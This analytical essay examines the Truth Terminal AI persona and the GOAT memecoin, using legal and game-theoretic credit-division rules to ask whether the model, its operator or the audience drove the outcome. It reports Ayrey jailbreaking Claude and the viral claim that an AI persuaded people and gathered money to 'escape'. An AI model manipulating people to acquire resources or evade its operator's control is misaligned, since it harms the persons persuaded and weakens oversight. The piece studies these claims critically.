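# Who wins followers for an AI persona: attributing agency between model, operator and audience

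## Truth Terminal and the claim that an AI recruited people

Truth Terminal is an AI program that has posted on the social network X since June 2024 under the name @truth_terminal. Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, built it and holds the login to its account. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the project about $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an unknown person issued a cryptocurrency named after one of the account's jokes, and traders drove its nominal value into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Many X users concluded that an AI had talked people into serving it.

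Whether they were right depends on who did what. An AI persona involves a model that generates the words, an operator who runs the model, and an audience that reads and reacts. Any of the three could account for much of the outcome. The same question arises with chatbots that have devoted users and with newer AI agents that write to strangers, and the answer determines how much we can learn from such cases about how well AI systems can win people over.

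### From the Infinite Backrooms to X

A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. *Terminal of Truth* (JW, 2024) calls such models prediction engines. To reply to a starting text, called the prompt, the software draws one fragment at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt can lead to many different replies, and a person who asks ten times can keep the best one. A setting called the temperature controls how often less likely fragments are drawn. If three fragments have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at the neutral temperature of 1, a temperature of 2 changes these to roughly 47, 33 and 19 per cent, so the least likely fragment comes up nearly twice as often.

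Ayrey's project began with two such models exchanging messages. *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a chronology by the crypto news site Blockworks, dates the opening of his website, the Infinite Backrooms, to 19 March 2024. On it, two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus conversed without end. JW says the models had no human instructions. *Truth Terminal*, an online reconstruction and the most detailed account of the affair, contradicts this. Ayrey's opening prompt invited the models to explore their dreams, told them they were in a safe environment and gave them a "safeword" in case things went too far.

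The transcripts filled up with mysticism, mock scripture and odd drawings made of keyboard characters. Ayrey picked out conversations about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the 1990s web, and in April he published a paper on them, *When AIs Play God(se)*, with Claude as co-author and a "Department of Divine Shitposting" as its home institution. The paper presents a joke religion, the Goatse Gospel, as an example of the belief systems that language models might generate. Ayrey then fine-tuned a second model, training a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama further on the conversations and the paper, a small and peculiar set of texts. On 17 June 2024 he connected this model to X. It posted through a simulated command line, and its prompt included a warning that it sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and a description of the posting command as its "best friend".

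For almost three weeks the account posted musings and light jokes that didn't mention goatse. The reconstruction dates the first mention to 8 July, about three hours after a user asked a question containing the words "deep shitposts", but Blockworks reports that the account was discussing a "goatse singularity" a day earlier. From then on the gospel was the account's declared purpose. The reconstruction treats the change as a trigger activating a dormant behaviour. The facts don't seem to require that explanation, since Ayrey had trained the model on a paper about goatse.

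### The grant and the token

Money arrived the same week. Ayrey had posted an image of the model's plans for a hypothetical $5 million, and on 8 July Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, responded with a call to "FREE" the account. Ettinger describes what followed in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*. The account posted that it was in talks with Andreessen about him buying it, and Andreessen asked whether he could give it a grant instead. The account's reply listed a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen agreed and sent 0.86643115 bitcoin.

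Accounts differ on where the bitcoin went. JW writes that Andreessen paid into an address the AI had specified. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an Argentine column of June 2026 that cites no sources, says the model made up an address that did not exist and Ayrey supplied a working one. The reconstruction says only that the money went to Ayrey's wallet. Ettinger could not tell whether the model could interact with that wallet. Somebody soon moved most of the money out of it through a series of other wallets. JW is definite that Ayrey has the private keys to the later holdings and that the model cannot transfer anything on its own.

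During the talks with Andreessen, the account had also proposed its own token, open only to people who had engaged with it to a certain level. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users in response began to "farm" interactions with the account in the hope of qualifying. That interest faded over the summer, and no such token appeared.

The token that did appear was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that trades on a joke or a trend. WTOP News' *Cómo Trump ganó más de US$ 1.000 millones con criptomonedas* (2026) explains that memecoins have no intrinsic value, so their prices tend to shoot up and then collapse. On 10 October 2024, at 10:11 p.m. in the reconstruction's timeline, the account posted about an invented species, "Goatseus Maximus". By 11:17 p.m. a token of that name existed, with the ticker GOAT, and a crypto enthusiast had told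 the account about it. At 1:16 a.m. Ayrey himself asked the model whether it endorsed the token. Twelve minutes later the model endorsed it, in one version calling GOAT "a funny meme that has people excited".

Other people contributed too. Squiffs writes that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the account into talking about it. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, also points to swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular memes and advertise coins based on them, and to a user who invited Truth Terminal to publish a wallet address so that people could send it tokens. Nobody has publicly identified GOAT's creator. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something of the kind, while Ettinger describes the token's makers as "supposedly unaffiliated" with him.

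Within about two weeks of its launch, GOAT had a market capitalisation of almost $900 million, and it later passed $1 billion. By 5 June 2026 it had fallen to $13.53 million, according to Sanders (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Hits 24 Hour Trading Volume of $6.26 Million*. The account is still running. MDZ reports that it has 250,000 followers and that Ayrey has set up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to manage the assets. According to the same column, the model still has no access to its token wallet, which was worth $66 million at its peak, and programmers still send it new memecoins in the hope of a mention. Lazar counted about 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet in October 2024, worth about $2 million at the token's highest price, so the rest of the $66 million must have come from later gifts and other tokens, if that figure is right at all.

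### The claim that went viral

The story reached people outside the crypto world through a post by AISafetyMemes, an X account about AI risk. According to the core of the post, which Ettinger quotes, Andreessen had sent $50,000 to an AI agent three months earlier "to help it escape into the wild", and the agent had now "spawned" a currency worth $150 million. The account also wrote that two AIs had created a meme, and that another AI had become obsessed with it, had spread it "like a memetic supervirus" and was on its way to becoming a millionaire.

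In its full form, the claim is that a language model with a fixed goal got many people to act on its behalf and give it resources by being funny and persuasive. This matters to people who worry about losing control of AI, because a system that can obtain money and helpers by talking does not need a body, a bank account or anybody's permission. The reconstruction also takes this side. It argues that the episode demonstrates that AI can manipulate markets, although it attributes the effect to the model's training and not to any inner "desire". Its case rests on the sequence of events, in which the account announced that it wanted a film, a cryptocurrency and the spread of its gospel, and people then supplied money and a cryptocurrency. It also cites another token, $Russell, whose price rose 30 per cent within hours after the account briefly endorsed it on 21 October 2024.

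Some of Ayrey's own statements support the claim. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the model had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". In a post of 21 October 2024, which IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes, he listed a "misaligned language model" that "persuades human" as one step in the chain of events. He has a financial interest, since by Lazar's account he held 1.25 million GOAT of his own, but he is also the only person who saw all of it firsthand.

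Some of the press gave the model even more credit. Squiffs introduces the account as one "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", but later mentions the operators behind it and the traders who coaxed it. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* calls the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", while the same outlet's chronology says that Ayrey approved the posts. How closely he supervised them is disputed, but the endorsement was clearly a reply to a question from him.

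### A crypto story, or an early sign

Sceptics replied within a day or so that this was a story about crypto and hardly about AI. Ettinger quotes one, the X user vulturecorso: "The AI didn't plan or manipulate anyone." On this view, Ayrey had coached a bot into saying silly things, strangers had turned them into a meme, and the tokens in the wallet were gifts from traders. None of the wallet's contents came from investing Andreessen's grant.

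The other half of the sceptical argument is that nobody had given the model $150 million or anything close to it. Market capitalisation is the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens. If someone issues 200 million tokens and sells one to a friend for 50 cents, the market capitalisation is $100 million, but the issuer has received only 50 cents. GOAT, by contrast, had many buyers and sellers, and Lazar thought in late October 2024 that a good part of the wallet's holdings could probably have been turned into cash.

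The sceptics are right about the headline number and that the model did not issue the coin, but their account is weaker on two points. Andreessen made his grant three months before GOAT existed, so a craze for the token cannot explain it. Traders also had a very large number of memecoins to choose from, and Blockworks suggests that buyers could justify choosing this one because AI agents had been "months in the making" of it. If so, the belief that an AI was behind the token was part of why they bought it. The crypto explanation therefore has to include the AI, though it doesn't require the AI to have persuaded anybody.

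Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, sided with neither camp when he wrote about the episode two weeks after the launch. He said outright that humans were involved. A person created the coin, and the model could act only through Ayrey, whom Lazar described as its proxy, "the agent's agent". But the rise of GOAT began with exchanges between Truth Terminal, a second AI account called Fi, and a crowd of crypto bots, and nobody had planned the result. He therefore saw the episode as a forerunner of an economy in which AI agents trade and promote alongside people. He argued that existing institutions suit human strengths and weaknesses, and that the hard part will be foreseeing what many different agents will do to one another. He expected later operators to have worse motives than Ayrey, and he preferred open research to a ban, partly because small upsets of this kind might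 help prepare society for larger ones.

Lazar's reading is a forecast about future agents, and it can be true even if the viral claim is false. The forecast requires only that the pieces worked together once, with people filling the gaps. The viral claim is true only if the model caused people to act, and assessing that requires a closer look at what they did.

### Model, operator, audience and recruitment

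Ayrey asked Agnew, "what is the agent here?" He considered the model, the ideas in it, and the bot as it ran in practice, with him selecting among the branches of text it produced. Defining four terms makes the question easier to discuss. The model is the trained program that turns a prompt into text. The persona is the named character that the model plays consistently, here Truth Terminal. The operator is the person or team who trains, prompts, runs or filters the persona and holds its accounts, here Ayrey. The audience is everyone who reads, answers, funds, trades on or spreads what the persona puts out, which on X in October 2024 included many bots.

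Recruitment means getting a person to make a sacrifice that serves the persona's stated aims and that the person would not otherwise have made. Truth Terminal's stated aims, in a transcript from the Infinite Backrooms that Ettinger quotes, include self-improvement, more computing power, a token launch to raise $5 million, weird films, fart jokes and planting forests. Most of what people did around Truth Terminal does not meet this definition.

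| What people did | What it cost them | Likely reason | Recruitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the account | Nothing | Curiosity, amusement, trading tips | No |
| Joked along and reposted | A few minutes | Fun, attention | No, though it spread the gospel |
| Bought GOAT | Money at risk | Mostly hope of profit | Only if they would otherwise have kept out of memecoins |
| Sent tokens to the wallet | Tokens of uncertain value | Often hope of a mention | Rarely; much of it was advertising |
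| Gave money or work to the project | Money or time | Wish to see it continue | Yes, if the persona made the difference |

Following the account is the weakest sign of all, and headlines about an AI's "followers" rely on it. The account had 8,500 followers shortly after the grant, according to the transcript with the list of aims. Ettinger found 63,400 in the week after GOAT appeared, and Blockworks counted 113,000 soon afterwards. Many of the new followers had a financial reason to watch the account, because one of its posts could move a price.

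Buying a coin costs money, but it is weak evidence of persuasion. WTOP News lists possible motives for buying $TRUMP, the memecoin Donald Trump launched just before his second inauguration: support for the president, novelty, hope of a profit and, for some rich buyers, access to him at a dinner. That coin reached a valuation of $15 billion and then lost 97 per cent of it, with no AI persona involved. A trader who would otherwise have put the same money into another coin that night did nothing new because of Truth Terminal.

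Andreessen's grant is a better candidate for a case of an AI recruiting someone. It cost him money, though little by his standards, and it served aims the account had announced. It is impossible to know whether he would have paid a human comedian for the same jokes. It is also unclear whether he was backing the model or the man who had trained it and held the wallet.

Ayrey is the hardest case. He gave months of work to the persona's projects and says the model talked him into it, which appears to meet every part of the definition. But he also wrote the paper the model learned from and chose which branches of the model's text to follow, so if it did recruit him, he had helped produce the words that persuaded him.

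## How to divide credit among contributors who depend on one another

Ayrey trained the model and chose among its outputs, the model wrote the jokes, and strangers built a market around one of them. The AI's share of the result is hard to determine, partly because nobody knows what would have happened without the model, without Ayrey or without the crowd. Even with that knowledge, the question might have no single answer, because several sensible rules divide credit differently when contributors depend on one another. The choice of rule depends on what the answer is for.

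### The but-for test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test in Anglo-American law is the "but-for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Applied to quantities, the same comparison gives a contributor's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that contributor.

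This test fits the idea of recruitment well, since recruitment also depends on what people would otherwise have done. But too many things pass it. GOAT would not have existed without Ayrey, but it also needed the model, the unknown person who issued the coin and whoever put the goatse image online in the 1990s. The encyclopedia's example is the defeat of the Spanish Armada, for which oxygen over England, Scottish timber and Henry VIII's obesity were probably all necessary. So even if none of this would have happened without the AI, we may learn very little about the AI from that fact.

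In other cases, we find too few causes if we use the but-for test. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire was necessary, so under the test neither caused the damage. Courts reject that conclusion. The same problem arises on a larger scale with crowds. GOAT's price would still have soared if any one buyer had stayed out, but the buyers clearly had something to do with the rise.

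The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Some insurance policies covered business losses resulting from cases of disease near the insured premises. The court held that all the COVID-19 cases in the country up to the date of a government measure were equally effective causes of it, although no single case was necessary or sufficient. It rejected the insurers' argument that a few local cases had not caused the restrictions that closed businesses, since the government would have imposed them anyway. It also refused to weigh local cases against the rest, calling this unworkable and unreasonable.

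Legal theorists have proposed a repair called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Each fire passes, and so does each buyer who belongs to some group just large enough to push up the price. But the test gives only a yes or no, so it can't determine each contributor's share.

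Comparing what happened with what would have happened without a contributor also requires deciding what would have replaced that contributor. The encyclopedia describes a defendant who destroys a life preserver, after which a sailor drowns. We can imagine that she left it alone or that heavy seas destroyed it instead. For Truth Terminal, "without the model" could mean an account that never posts, an account run by an ordinary Llama without Ayrey's training, or Ayrey writing the jokes himself. The model's contribution looks large compared with an account that never posts, but it might look small compared with the work of Ayrey, a funny designer with a good feel for the internet.

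### An example with invented numbers

A hypothetical persona on a social network asks the public for money and work. The fictional figures below show how many people would give either one, depending on which contributors are present. Nobody has measured comparable figures for Truth Terminal.

| Who is present | People who act | What this might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | A program that nobody runs |
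| Operator alone | 0 | A designer with no persona and no public |
| Audience alone | 100 | People who would have backed a similar joke anyway |
| Model and operator | 50 | A private demonstration for acquaintances |
| Model and audience | 200 | An off-the-shelf bot that nobody trains or filters |
| Operator and audience | 300 | The designer writes the posts himself |
| All three | 1,000 | The persona as it actually ran |

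Without the model, 300 people would have acted, so its but-for contribution is 1,000 − 300 = 700. The operator's is 1,000 − 200 = 800 and the audience's is 1,000 − 50 = 950. These add up to 2,450, although only 1,000 people acted. Most of the 1,000 acted only because all three contributors were present, so the method counts them three times. The model's contribution of 700 therefore does not mean that the operator and the audience account for the other 300.

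Epidemiologists run into this problem with real data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites 2017 estimates of the fraction of oesophageal cancer deaths attributable to each of five risk factors: smoking (39.1 per cent), alcohol (31.8), a diet low in fruit (19.0), high body mass index (18.6) and chewing tobacco (7.3). These add up to 115.8 per cent, before counting any other cause. The error also occurs in the other direction. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that some people have taken a figure of about 25 per cent for the major risk factors for breast cancer to imply that 75 per cent of the disease has no known cause. That doesn't follow, because the fractions for different causes don't have to add up to 100 per cent.

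### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule for dividing credit so that the shares always add up to the total. Under this rule, the contributors join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for whatever it adds on joining. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central concept in the theory of cooperative games.

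With three contributors there are six orders. For the model, they work out as follows.

| Order of joining | People who act before the model joins | After it joins | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, operator, audience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, audience, operator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator, model, audience | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Audience, model, operator | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Operator, audience, model | 300 | 1,000 | 700 |
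| Audience, operator, model | 300 | 1,000 | 700 |

The credits sum to 1,550, and a sixth of that is about 258. The general formula for contributor i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of contributors, S is a group that doesn't include i, |S| is its size and v(S) is the result the group would achieve. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the probability that exactly this group has joined before i in a random order, and the second is what i adds to the group. With n = 3, this probability is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. The model's value is therefore (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 50) + (1/6 × 100) + (1/3 × 700), or about 258 again.

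| Rule | Model | Operator | Audience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for contribution | 700 | 800 | 950 | 2,450 |
| Shapley value | 258 | 308 | 433 | 1,000 |
| Banzhaf index | 212.5 | 262.5 | 387.5 | 862.5 |

The Shapley values in the table are rounded. The Banzhaf index, a rival rule, gives every group S the same weight (1/4 with three contributors), and its shares need not add up to the total. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) restates a well-known reason for preferring Shapley's rule. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same share, and nobody's share shrinks if they add at least as much to every group as before.

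These properties are attractive requirements for a fair division, but a fair division does not establish what each contributor caused. In the example, the audience alone brings in 100 people. The pairs add 350 beyond what their members achieve separately: 50 for model and operator, 100 for model and audience, and 200 for operator and audience. The remaining 550 people act only when all three contributors are present. Shapley's rule splits these 550 equally, so about 183 of the 258 people credited to the model come from a group that no single contributor or pair could have brought in. The cancer study avoids this by listing interactions separately. It assigns 41.9 per cent of the deaths to the five risk factors acting individually, about 32.7 per cent to combinations of them and 25.4 per cent to other causes. In the invented example, a similar approach would attribute 55 per cent of the result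 to the combination of all three contributors.

The shares also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. Suppose we count the model and its operator as one contributor, the persona. The persona alone brings in 50 people, and it adds 900 when it joins the audience, so its Shapley value is 475. When we counted the model and the operator separately, their shares added up to about 567, although the case was otherwise the same.

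Changing the baseline has an even larger effect. If the designer's own jokes would have moved 800 people instead of 300, the model's but-for contribution drops from 700 to 200 and its Shapley value from 258 to about 92. The persona's actual record would be the same in both cases, because only the last row of the table can be observed. Filling in the other rows requires experiments that remove or replace one contributor at a time.

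A random order also probably doesn't suit a persona, because a fine-tuned model can't arrive before the person who fine-tunes it. But if we credit the contributors in the order they really appeared, the operator gets nothing, the model gets 50 and the audience gets 950, simply because the audience came last. Averaging over orders prevents this, but includes some orders that could never have happened.

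### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern rate each contributor separately instead of dividing up the result. A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. A contributor that is not a cause has degree 0.

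Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, every vote for the winner is decisive, and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote is decisive, but any one would be if five other voters had switched sides, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a victory by 1,001 to 0, the degree falls to 1/501. This measure matches the intuition that an individual matters less in a large, unanimous crowd, and it suits the buyers of GOAT better than the but-for test does.

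Degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1, so they aren't shares of credit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities. In its example, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. If both vote for the winner, the first has degree 1 and the second has degree 1/2.

The measure applies to an event that either happened or didn't, so using it on the invented persona requires a threshold. If the event is that 1,000 people acted, every contributor was necessary and each has degree 1. If it is that at least 200 people acted, the audience still has degree 1, but the model and the operator have 1/2 each, because the audience needed only one of them to reach 200. If it is that at least 100 people acted, the audience would have done that alone, and the model's degree is 0. The model's responsibility therefore ranges from full to none depending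 on the size of the event. Truth Terminal's model, for example, could have quite different degrees of responsibility for the existence of some joke coin in October 2024 and for the rise of one coin to almost $900 million.

### Cause, intention and authority

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions, but they define a separate "degree of blame" that depends on what someone knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because before the shots each had a one in ten chance of being the killer. By the same reasoning, what Ayrey expected to happen when he asked the model about GOAT affects how we judge his question, even though it doesn't change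 what the question caused.

Intention matters for the audience too. Under a rule of Anglo-American law described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act can break the chain between an earlier act and a harm if the later actor acts freely, with serious fault, and independently of any motive the earlier actor supplied. Buying a memecoin is not usually a wrong, so the rule does not apply directly, but its condition about motive is very close to what recruitment requires. Traders seeking a quick profit brought their own motive, whereas the persona supplied the motive for anyone who sent money because its jokes made them want the project to continue.

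Authority means being entitled and able to decide what happens, and people can have it over things they did not cause or intend. An operator who lets a model post unsupervised has authority over posts he never read. A model can write the sentence that moves a price without having authority over whether that sentence is posted. In the case of Truth Terminal, Ayrey's control of the account and the wallet mostly settles who had authority, but not how much the model's words mattered.

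### What "autonomous" can mean

In much of the dispute about Truth Terminal, people used the word "autonomous" for all of these things at once. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats agency as the capacity to act without external direction or control. It grades AI systems on a scale from those that can do a single automated task to those that do every task without oversight, but adds that the field has no standard way of measuring where a system belongs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a 2025 judgment that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation. Truth Terminal, like nearly every other AI system, falls somewhere between the two ends of such a scale.

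Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, draw a more useful distinction between intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy. A system has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception, learning and experience rather than strictly following pre-programmed rules. It has execution autonomy if others cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. They argue that current AI agents often have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, since an administrator can switch off the servers. Truth Terminal fits this description. Nobody scripted its jokes, but Ayrey could have taken it offline at any time. His selection also makes it hard to know how far the account set its own course.

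Allen and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from automation. They argue that a crypto wallet only removes the need for a person to approve each of an AI agent's payments, and does not make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. Wallet developers, by contrast, often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because the agent can then earn and spend for itself. Truth Terminal had no access to its wallet, so it lacked even automated payments.

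Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of AI investment agents, lists Truth Terminal among projects that describe trades on dashboards or in posts but give no blockchain addresses for verifying them. It concludes that observing a project isn't enough to verify its autonomy. Lazar could count the GOAT in a wallet but couldn't tell from the balance who decided what to do with it.

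In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes delegated from autonomous agents by who holds authority over them. An agent is delegated if it acts for a principal under a mandate that the principal can withdraw. It is autonomous if no principal retains authority over what it does. The origin of the agent's goals doesn't matter. Neither does ownership, because the power to switch a system off is different from a mandate to direct its behaviour. A self-driving car is a delegated agent if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip, even though most people would call it autonomous.

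Ferreira's test is awkward to apply to Truth Terminal. The system's goals came from a paper by Ayrey, but that does not make it delegated under Ferreira's definition, so one common sceptical argument fails on that definition. Ayrey did select among its outputs and control the account, which suggests that he retained authority. But a mandate also has to authorise action on the principal's behalf, and Ayrey has described himself as acting on the model's behalf. If so, he still held the authority, because he could stop helping whenever he liked and the model could not dismiss him. Truth Terminal also may not have been an agent at all in Ferreira's sense, which requires lasting commitments, perception of a situation, a judgment of what matters in it, a choice among permitted actions and revision in response to feedback. A system that lacks even one of these is at most a "delegated system".

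None of these definitions measures persuasion. A bot with no wallet and a strict supervisor might be very persuasive, and an agent that nobody can shut down might post for years without attracting any interest. Establishing whether Ayrey was in control therefore would not establish whether the model persuaded people.

### Whether the agency was collective

In his interview with Agnew, Ayrey suggested several possible agents, the most unusual of which was the ideas in the model. He thought these ideas were compelling enough that people felt an urge to make coins out of them. He also said that the case did not fit neatly into the usual talk of agents, and that he did not know exactly what was happening. Elsewhere in the interview he went further, saying that stories themselves have agency and that a large body of text "comes to life" when a language model absorbs it.

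Agnew replied that even among humans, agency is "a collectively-produced phenomenon" and does not really belong to individuals. Ayrey said he was coming to the same conclusion: "We don't have our memes. Our memes have us."

This view has considerable merit because it recognises that the outcome could depend on a combination nobody designed, which the viral story and the sceptical reply both miss. In the invented example, the effect of that combination is the 550 people who act only when everyone is present. The view also explains why Ayrey could not locate the agent by examining the parts. The model's text reached the public through his choices, the crowd's reactions gave him and the model new material, and traders then had a reason to produce more reactions. An observer who credits whoever acted last will get a different answer depending on where in this loop they stop.

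Treating the ideas as an agent is harder to defend. The Goatse Gospel reached people only because Claude's conversations produced it, Ayrey selected it, a second model repeated it and users passed it on. Giving the gospel its own share of the credit would count that work twice. Some ideas spread more easily than others, and a dull gospel would presumably have failed with the same model and operator, but the gospel's appeal is a property of what the contributors made and passed on.

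The larger weakness of the collective view is that it quantifies nothing. It is equally true whether any other chatbot could replace the model or no other model would do, yet these cases have opposite implications for how persuasive AI systems are. It would also be true if the operator had written every post himself and pretended that a machine had. To tell such cases apart, we need to know how the result changes when one contributor changes and the rest stay the same.

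Particular people can still be answerable for a result they caused jointly. When several people's acts were each necessary for a harm and sufficient only together, Anglo-American courts commonly hold each person fully liable without first working out how much each one caused. In October 2024 the contributors also had very different powers to stop what was happening. Ayrey could have silenced the account with a few clicks, which no trader could do. Once GOAT was trading, though, he couldn't make people stop buying it.

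## What the model contributed

Before Truth Terminal posted anything, its model had gone through several rounds of training and selection, some by Meta and Anthropic and the rest by Ayrey. Much of what X users took for the AI's own personality came from a particular decision or accident during that process.

### Two Claudes in conversation

Pretraining a language model on a vast body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a homework question, it may add a second question, as on a worksheet. Companies usually train the model further so that it answers like a helpful assistant, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Opus. Jailbreaking means prompting a model so that it drops the assistant's habits. According to Pirate Wires' *the first ai meme god* (2025), a profile based on interviews with Ayrey, he jailbroke Claude because he hoped it would combine existing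 ideas into new ones.

In early 2024 he held long chats with Claude about consciousness, sex and vanishing into the void, and nudged it a little further each time. He then automated the process to free up his evenings. In the Infinite Backrooms, his prompts primed one copy of Claude with ideas about self-awareness, while a prompt then popular among AI hobbyists made the other copy imitate a computer. Each copy's output was the other's input, so every mystical phrase became part of the next prompt and made more mysticism likely, whereas a person would have changed the subject sooner or later.

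The archive grew to about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that about a third of them converged on concepts from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism, and that the two copies sometimes tried to "fuse" and finish each other's sentences. According to Know Your Meme, an X user called repligate pointed out recurring themes in the conversations on 19 March 2024, the day the archive's site opened.

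Ayrey's prompts do not fully explain these themes. *A Conversation on Consciousness with Anthropic's Claude* (Shanahan, 2024) is a 43,000-word exchange with the same model, held on 6 and 7 March, before the Backrooms existed. It covers Buddhist notions of self and liberation, and "hyperstition", the idea that a fiction can make itself real by spreading. Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, also began with a jailbreak and asked about consciousness, so his conversation isn't a neutral sample. But two people working separately got similar material from Claude, which suggests that the model supplied a good part of the mysticism.

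The Goatse Gospel was a much rarer product. It came from a single conversation, in which the two copies of Claude wrote verses declaring the profane sacred and promising insight to anyone who gazed at the goatse image. If only one conversation in a thousand produced a complete joke religion, an archive of 9,000 would contain about nine. The archive was smaller when Ayrey found the Gospel, but he still had many conversations to choose from. He says he saw at once that it was "quite a sticky meme", and he turned the transcript into a doctrine. Delphi Digital's *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT* dates his paper on the Gospel to 20 April 2024.

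### What went into the second model

Accounts of the training data conflict. According to JW and the reconstruction *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey fine-tuned Llama on the paper and on Backrooms conversations, about 500 of the strangest according to the reconstruction. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he built the training set from his own chats because he wanted an AI clone of himself to keep up an endless conversation with Claude. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* also gives simulated conversations between Ayrey and an AI as the project's purpose. Ayrey described the training data to Agnew as "a sort of corruption" of his chats and put its size at about 500 megabytes.

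That size is hard to reconcile with either version. At about six characters per English word, 500 megabytes of plain text hold more than 80 million words. Five hundred conversations as long as Shanahan's would total only about 21 million, and Ayrey can't have typed 80 million words himself in a few months. Unless his figure is wrong, the set must have contained a great deal of text by Claude, many repeated copies of the same chats, or both. He most likely mixed his own chats with Backrooms material.

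The reconstruction gives the starting model as Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version in late July 2024, when the account had already been posting for five weeks. ChainCatcher's "llama3-70b-base" fits the dates. It also means that Ayrey started from a base model, which had not been trained to behave like an assistant. The reconstruction's claim that he had fine-tuned Claude itself on material from the forum 4chan is probably a mistake, because Anthropic does not give out the files needed to retrain Claude, and Pirate Wires describes only prompts.

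### The sampling error

Ayrey says a mistake in his code spoiled the clone by oversampling exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests, so that these exchanges made up most of the training data. One such request was for goatse memes featuring the Minions, the cartoon characters.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers so that the training texts become more probable. In simplified form, it minimises this quantity:

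L = − Σ w(i) × log p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability that the model assigns to text i, and w(i) is that text's share of the training set. A text that appears twenty times therefore counts twenty times as much in training as a text that appears once. Suppose Ayrey had 1,000 chats and Claude refused him in 50 of them. If the code included each of those 50 chats twenty times, the set would contain 1,000 copies of refused requests and 950 other chats, so refused requests would make up 51 per cent. A model that learned these proportions exactly would start a conversation in the provocative manner about half the time, instead of one time in twenty. In practice the shift can be larger, because one crude remark in the prompt makes another more likely.

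The clone was supposed to play Ayrey's part, so the surplus of refusals presumably taught it to make requests that Claude turns down, rather than to be prudish itself. Ayrey had wanted a copy of his curious, reflective side, but he got what Pirate Wires describes as a nihilistic, attention-seeking teenage version of him, formed by the web forums of the early 2000s and by trolling in the online game World of Warcraft. Both sides of him were in the chats, and the error changed their proportions.

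The evidence for this account is thin. It rests on Ayrey's word, in an article published nine months after the launch, and nobody outside the project has compared the model with one trained on a balanced dataset. An accident also makes a better story than a deliberate attempt to build a foul-mouthed bot, especially for a man who presents the persona as a being in its own right. Still, the mechanism is ordinary and would produce a voice like the persona's.

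### Where the persona's traits came from

The table gives the most plausible origins of four traits. Without the training data, nobody can put percentages on them.

| Trait | Pretraining | Fine-tuning texts | Ayrey's own requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of goatse and forum slang | Probably present already, from web text | Made it far more frequent | Some concerned goatse |
| Goatse as a religion | Scripture, mystical writing and memes as raw material | Claude's verses and Ayrey's paper | He pushed Claude towards the esoteric |
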